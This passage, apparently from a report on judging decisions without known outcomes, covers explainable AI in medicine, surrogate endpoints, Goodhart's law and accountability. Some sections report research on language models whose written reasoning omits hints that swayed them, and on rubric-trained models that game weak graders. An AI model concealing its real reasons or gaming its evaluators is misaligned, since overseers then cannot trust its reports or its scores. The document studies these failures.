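The largest of these experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), had a discouraging result. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw the patients' laboratory results and chest X-rays, and then estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

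The clinicians judged two cases without help and six with predictions from an AI model. In three of the six, the researchers had made the model systematically biased. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without help, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The figures in the table are this baseline plus the changes that Jabbour and colleagues reported.

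| Model's predictions | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be chance. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly didn't reverse the full drop.

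The clinicians had a real opportunity to notice the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But an explanation only helps a clinician see that the model relied on the wrong features. The clinician still has to conclude that the model's advice is unreliable, set it aside and work out the diagnosis alone.

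More recent evidence also gives little support to heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of about fifty studies as low risk for bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map, a further gain that was not statistically significant. Because the heat map came last, even that small gain could reflect practice or extra time with the scans.

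People can like an explanation without being helped by it. In another of the eight studies, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Participants understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations best, which show how the input would have to differ for the model to give another answer. For an X-ray, this could be the same image with a clear lung. The participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust helps only if the model is right.

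For the same reason, a study that includes only correct advice can make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the advice was correct in every case. Anything that made clinicians more willing to follow the advice, including a confident tone, would have raised their accuracy, but would have lowered it if the advice had been incorrect.

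A hospital could test whether its doctors use explanations by occasionally giving them false ones in a simulation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, describes how to do this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors offered to explain the AI's insulin dose, so that each factor had the wrong weight. Experts checked that no shuffled explanation described a rare but plausible case. The clinicians didn't know about the change. If doctors are as confident in a dose with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, the explanation is reassuring them without helping them judge the dose.

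Most of these experiments tested pictures or lists of factors, so they don't show that written reasons are equally unhelpful. A doctor can check a test result in a urologist's letter against the patient's record, but a heat map makes no such statements to check. Written reasons can also mislead, though, as studies of persuasion show, and their author, human or machine, may not know what produced the judgment.

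### Reasons that did not drive the judgment

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

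People may know more about their reasons when they have worked on a question for weeks. But these experiments show that a person can sincerely give an unfaithful explanation.

Researchers test language models in a similar way, by changing the prompt and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the change. Suppose a model answers A to 100 multiple-choice questions. The researchers ask the same questions again with a note that a professor favors B, and the model switches to B on 40. The note must have influenced most of those 40 answers, since a model rarely switches to the suggested answer by chance. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only ten of them, the model's faithfulness score is 10/40, or 25%.

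In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used this method with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Much newer models have replaced both, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. The test also covers only influences that researchers plant, so a model could acknowledge every hint and still leave out an influence from its training that nobody thought to test.

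The method is useful for written judgments because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Suppose a hospital gives 100 urologists a patient's file and another 100 the same file with only the patient's occupation changed. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second recommend surgery, occupation changed the recommendation for at least about a fifth of urologists. If none of their letters mentions occupation, many of the letters omit a factor that affected the recommendation.

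*TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how convincing an explanation can be when its author already knows the answer. To create training data for a forecasting system, the researchers had a language model write the reasoning behind forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand and traffic. The model could see what had happened but was told not to cite any specific future value. Two reviewers checked a sample for factual errors and for contradictions with the data or the conclusion, and passed 97.7% of the forecasting explanations. That check is reasonable for training data. But a reader who took these explanations for a record of how someone had forecast the future would be mistaken, and even a careful reading would not reveal that the model had seen the outcome.

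Unfaithful reasons do the most damage when readers use them to predict what the author will do next. If a urologist's letter cites sound evidence for monitoring but the patient's occupation influenced the advice, that patient can still rely on the evidence. But a reader who expects the urologist to give the same advice to another patient with the same scan and a different job may be wrong.

### When an accurate but unexplained judgment is acceptable

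A hospital can reasonably use an unexplained system to read scans if it has tested the system on similar patients and found it better than the alternatives, and if it keeps checking the results. It is also reasonable to rely on a forecaster who gives only numbers, if the forecaster has a long record on similar questions. The patient needs the urologist's reasons for recommending monitoring, but he doesn't need to know how the software reads his scan. The council owes the cleaner its reasons even if it rarely makes mistakes.

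London's argument is much weaker when nobody can test accuracy. Doctors could accept lithium without understanding it because they could observe what it did for patients. American officials in September 1962 had no comparable way to test an estimate of what Khrushchev intended. If they had received only the word "unlikely", they could have relied only on the board's reputation. London's rule is to use a system only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, so the rule does not support using an unexplained system for a task that nobody can test.

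An explanation doesn't replace a missing test, since its author may be wrong or may have had other reasons for the judgment. But readers can often check a premise when they can't check the conclusion. An official could look up the Soviet practice that the board relied on and ask whether it was a good guide to what Khrushchev would do. When new reports arrived from Cuba, the official would also know which part of the argument they cast doubt on.

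The danger is greatest when a judgment affects the evidence later used to test it, as when doctors withdraw life support from comatose patients because they wrongly believe that patients with a certain clinical sign never wake up. An AI system that learned this rule from the hospital's records would seem to be right every time. London would rightly object that these deaths can't validate the system, which leaves the hospital with no test of its accuracy for these patients. If the system names the sign, a specialist from a hospital that keeps treating such patients can reply that some of them wake up, but if it gives only a zero probability of recovery, the specialist doesn't know which belief to challenge.

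## Conditions under which another target may replace accuracy

A trial of a cancer drug may need ten years to show whether patients live longer, so medical researchers often measure whether tumors shrink instead. They call this kind of early substitute for a later outcome a surrogate endpoint. Statisticians have worked out when a surrogate is trustworthy, and much of what they learned applies to reasoning scores and rubrics, which evaluators also use before they know the truth.

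### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known test in 1989. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies it to multiple sclerosis, asking whether relapses in the first year of treatment can stand in for worsening disability over two years. In plain words, relapses pass the test if four things are true:

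1. The drug reduces disability.
2. The drug reduces relapses.
3. Patients with more relapses tend to have more disability.
4. Once you know how many relapses a patient had, knowing whether the patient took the drug tells you nothing more about disability.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the drug's whole effect on disability must show up in the relapses. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes this as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to test. Researchers usually check whether the drug's effect on disability stops being statistically significant after they adjust for relapses, but in a small trial that can happen because there are too few patients. The test also requires disability data, so researchers can validate a surrogate only for drugs whose effect on disability they have already measured. For a new drug, they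 have to assume that it works in a similar way to those drugs.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe as a risk factor for cardiac death. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. The trial's researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, the surrogate, before randomly assigning the patient to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

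A drug can reduce extra heartbeats without reducing deaths, even when the two are correlated. Suppose half of all patients have many extra beats, and 10% of them die within a year, compared with 2% of the other half. Overall, 6% die. If the extra beats cause the additional deaths, a drug that leaves everyone with few extra beats could cut deaths to 2%. If the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, the damage remains and 6% still die, or more if the drug also harms the heart in some other way. Before the trial, the correlation fits all of these possibilities equally well.

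A surrogate can also exaggerate a real benefit. In the ProtecT prostate cancer trial, the cancer spread in about half as many surgery patients as monitored men, but the two groups differed little in deaths from prostate cancer within fifteen years. A urologist who had seen only the figures for spread might have expected surgery to save far more lives in that time than it did. A larger difference in deaths may still appear later, so the figures for spread matter, but they are a poor substitute for the fifteen-year death rate.

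### Combining several early measures

Economists have a similar problem with job training and schooling, which can affect people's earnings for decades. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. Suppose a school district tries smaller classes and finds that they raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Records of older students show that each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-point higher percentage chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 1-point higher chance. The index predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by

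4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points

The prediction depends on three assumptions. First, the students in small and large classes must be similar at the start, which random assignment takes care of. Second, smaller classes must affect graduation only through the test scores, which would be false if they also improved behavior that the tests don't measure. Third, the scores must predict graduation in the experiment just as they did in the older records. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability and point out that researchers rarely state it.

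Athey and colleagues also prove that the assumptions can't be tested with these two sets of data. Testing them requires a case where the long-term outcome is known, so they used a California job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early results predict later ones. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate effects close to the actual nine-year effects at Riverside. For employment, the estimate had a standard error 35% smaller than the one based on all nine years of data. They suggest building a "library" of indices that have passed such tests, so that evaluators of future training programs can look up which early measures to trust.

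Using several measures helps partly because it is harder to raise all of them without improving the outcome they stand for. If a company's past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so its clicks would greatly overstate its sales. Time spent on the website would partly correct this error, since most of these people leave at once.

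Researchers built the marker score for forecasters' rationales much like a surrogate index, by learning its weights from forecasts with known outcomes. An intelligence office that used the score to decide which memos to check first would need comparability, meaning that the markers are related to accuracy in memos as they are in tournaments. It wouldn't need to know why they are related. But if the office used the score to decide whether a training course had made its analysts more accurate, it would also need to know that the course couldn't raise the score without raising accuracy. Extra heartbeats, similarly, were a good way to identify patients at high risk but a very poor way to judge the drugs given to suppress them.

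### When a writing tool raises every score

Suppose an office writes 100 memos a year, and 60 of them reach the right conclusion. Fifty of the 100 memos get a high reasoning score, and 40 of those are right. Of the 50 with low scores, 20 are right. The office then starts rewarding high scores, and its analysts get a writing tool that adds comparison cases, caveats and a section on alternatives. Every memo now gets a high score, but the conclusions are the same as they would have been without the tool.

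| | Memos with high scores | Of these, right | Memos with low scores | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the tool | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Half the analysts use it | 75 | 50 (67%) | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Everyone uses it | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 | – |

Accuracy hasn't changed, but a manager who still relied on the old figures would think it had risen from 60% to 80%. The office has also lost its way of telling which memos need a second look. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

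The damage depends on whether the tool raises all scores equally. If it added two points to every memo's score on a scale with no upper limit, the ranking would stay the same and the office would only have to raise its pass mark. But the tool will probably help weak memos most, because strong ones already have the features that the score rewards. It may also do some good, since a memo that lays out its alternatives is easier to argue with, but that benefit is not the same as accuracy.

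### Language models trained on rubrics

Developers of language models now reward stand-ins for accuracy on a very large scale. A model writes several answers to each question, a second model scores them against a rubric, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then used three stronger models to check the results.

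Some of the gains came from exploiting the grader's mistakes. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

But a good grader could not make up for an incomplete rubric. When comparing medical answers, the three stronger models chose the trained model's on 85.8% of questions if they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% if they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include and under 9%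 to checking for errors or things it should avoid.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger gap. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, the benchmark of health conversations. Its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

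The researchers could predict the problem by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the rubric score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under a rubric that adds up points, a model can therefore skip the hard decision and gain more points elsewhere. When the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only if the answer met every criterion in a group, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still far below where it started. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made no difference.

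These results don't mean that training on a rubric always makes answers worse. In the same experiments, two judges who saw no rubric strongly preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing to the original's, and they disagreed about its scientific answers. Other language models also judged quality in both studies, and they may share blind spots, although physicians wrote the criteria for the HealthBench comparison. Still, a rising total score can hide a decline in something important. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found the same pattern within rubrics, where scores for some aspects of quality fell as the total rose.

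*Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitored for this by regularly grading a model's answers to unfamiliar questions twice, once with the grader used in training and once with a stronger model from another company. A widening gap between the two scores meant that the model was learning to raise its score from the training grader without improving its answers to match. An office could do the same by having a reviewer whose scores never affect anyone's pay grade a few memos each month. Before rewarding high scores, it could also delete the most important caveat from each of fifty old memos and check whether their scores fall.

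Analysts change their habits more slowly than a model in training. But an analyst with a language model can ask for ten versions of a memo, all with the same conclusion, and submit the one that scores best. That is enough to produce the result in the last row of the table above, even if the analyst doesn't know how the score works.

### Accountability for process or for outcomes

Long before language models, managers had to choose whether to hold analysts accountable for their process, meaning how they reach a judgment, or for outcomes, meaning whether the judgment turns out right. Directive 203's standards are mostly about process. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the case for each approach.

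Process accountability is fairer than outcome accountability when luck strongly affects results. Analysts who fear punishment for an unlucky forecast may stay close to the consensus or defend a failing forecast for too long. People can also game outcome measures. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases, at a cost to the company. An analyst could choose easy questions or insist that a failed forecast was "just off on timing".

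Outcome accountability, which judges experts by whether they turn out to be right, discourages box-ticking. It also protects dissenters who turn out to be right even though their colleagues complain about sloppy methods. Tetlock and Mellers don't think theory can settle whether to hold experts accountable for outcomes or for process, and they recommend experiments, including some that combine the two.

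A companion article, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), warns against a cruder form of outcome accountability, in which an agency issues more warnings after being blamed for missing an attack, then fewer after being blamed for false alarms. The agency trades one kind of error for another without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies instead compare supervisors' ratings of analysts' processes with the accuracy of those analysts' later judgments. The two should be correlated if the official standards work. The comparison could also expose supervisors who simply give high ratings to analysts they agree with.

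Researchers ran an experiment on this question in the last year of IARPA's forecasting tournament. They gave 1,850 people the same training and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of accountability. The first group knew it would be judged only on accuracy, the second only on the quality of its process, and the third on both equally. Participants had ten months to answer up to 137 questions.

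The process score was a serious attempt to find a substitute for accuracy. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, about eleven trained forecasters rated how useful and insightful each rationale was. The table shows how accurate each group's average forecast was, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, and how often a rationale led a reader to change a forecast.

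| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Rationales that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Forecasters rewarded for good process wrote more persuasive rationales but made less accurate forecasts, and the accuracy gap was larger on questions asked later in the season. In every group, people who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate, but rewarding the methods did not improve accuracy.

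For individual forecasters, as opposed to group averages, the gap between process and outcome accountability was small, and it disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. A different process score might have done better. The people accountable for outcomes also learned from about three resolved questions a month, which an analyst studying a foreign leader's intentions doesn't get. Many intelligence questions depend heavily on luck and are highly political. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't help on tasks with either trait, and sometimes made performance worse.

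### Four questions before choosing a target

An office that wants to evaluate written judgments by something other than accuracy can start with four questions:

1. Will the truth arrive later, at least for some of the judgments?
2. Has anyone tested the stand-in against the truth on similar cases?
3. Can the writer raise the score without improving the judgment?
4. Do people value the property for itself?

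If people value the property for itself, the office can evaluate it without making any claim about accuracy. If the office wants to treat the property as evidence of accuracy, it needs to test whether the two go together in similar cases. If it wants to reward the property as a substitute for accuracy, it also needs either a score that is hard to game or a regular supply of outcomes to detect when gaming begins.

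| | Estimate on Cuba | Brief on the traffic charge | Urologist's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the truth arrive? | It did within a month, but many leaders' intentions stay secret | Only if the council adopts the charge | Partly, as later tests may show that the cancer was riskier than it looked |
| Tested on similar cases? | Reasoning scores work moderately well on tournament forecasts, but remain untested on assessments | Hardly at all | Model graders apply criteria much as physicians do, but few tests compare the scores with patients' outcomes |
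| Can the writer game it? | Yes, by adding the expected headings and caveats | Yes, and the adviser has a reason to | Yes, by adding advice that the patient doesn't need |
| Valued for itself? | Officials need reasons that they can revisit when new reports arrive | Residents deserve to know why they must pay | The patient needs to understand his options |

For the Cuban estimate, a reasoning score could help an editor decide which drafts to send back, but an official couldn't use it to judge the likelihood of missiles in Cuba. If an agency promoted analysts on their scores, the scores would soon become less useful, even to editors. The agency should therefore keep the score out of promotions until it has tested the score on assessments.

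The case for replacing accuracy with another target is weakest for the traffic brief. The adviser wants to win, can choose which cities to mention, and will never be tested if the council says no. The council would do better to check the brief's figures and require a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, such as a 15% fall in rush-hour traffic within a year. It can still ask for clear reasons and an account of who will pay, because residents are entitled to those anyway.

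A hospital can judge the clarity of a urologist's letters by asking patients what they understood. Their answers don't show whether the urologist assessed their cancer correctly, but the hospital can check some of those assessments later.

### Checking a sample when the truth arrives

When some outcomes arrive, an office can use them to test its stand-in for accuracy. It should choose the judgments at random before anyone knows how they turned out, and include low-scoring ones so it can compare them with high-scoring ones. The person who looks up the outcome shouldn't know the score. If high-scoring judgments are right 80% of the time and low-scoring ones 60%, the office needs about 80 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small office might need several years to collect that many, or could pool its cases with other offices, as Athey and colleagues propose for surrogate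 indices.

The office should repeat the audit regularly, because the link between score and accuracy can weaken once analysts know about the score or get a new writing tool. It could also pay analysts for accuracy on the audited judgments alone. A bonus ten times as large on one judgment in ten gives the same average pay as a bonus on every judgment, so analysts who don't know which judgments will count have a reason to take care with all of them. But their pay would then depend more on luck, and Tetlock and Mellers note that people in unpredictable work tend to prefer a fixed salary. Using the audit only to test the score avoids that problem.

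An intelligence agency could audit its forecasts with the methods researchers have used on old reports. The audit should include some forecasts of political decisions, such as whether a government will sign a treaty by June, because a score that works for missile ranges may not work for intentions. Even then, a leader's public decisions may be easier to predict than secret ones.

The hospital could compare urologists' assessments with repeat biopsies in men who chose monitoring, and with laboratory examination of the prostate in men who had it removed. Men who chose radiotherapy would have neither, so the hospital should report how many assessments it couldn't check.

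The council can audit only one traffic charge, and only if it adopts that charge. It could introduce the charge for a six-month trial, record the adviser's prediction beforehand, and compare its traffic counts with those from similar streets in a city without a charge. If traffic then fell by 3% instead of the predicted 15%, the council would learn more about the adviser's forecast than it could from reading the brief.
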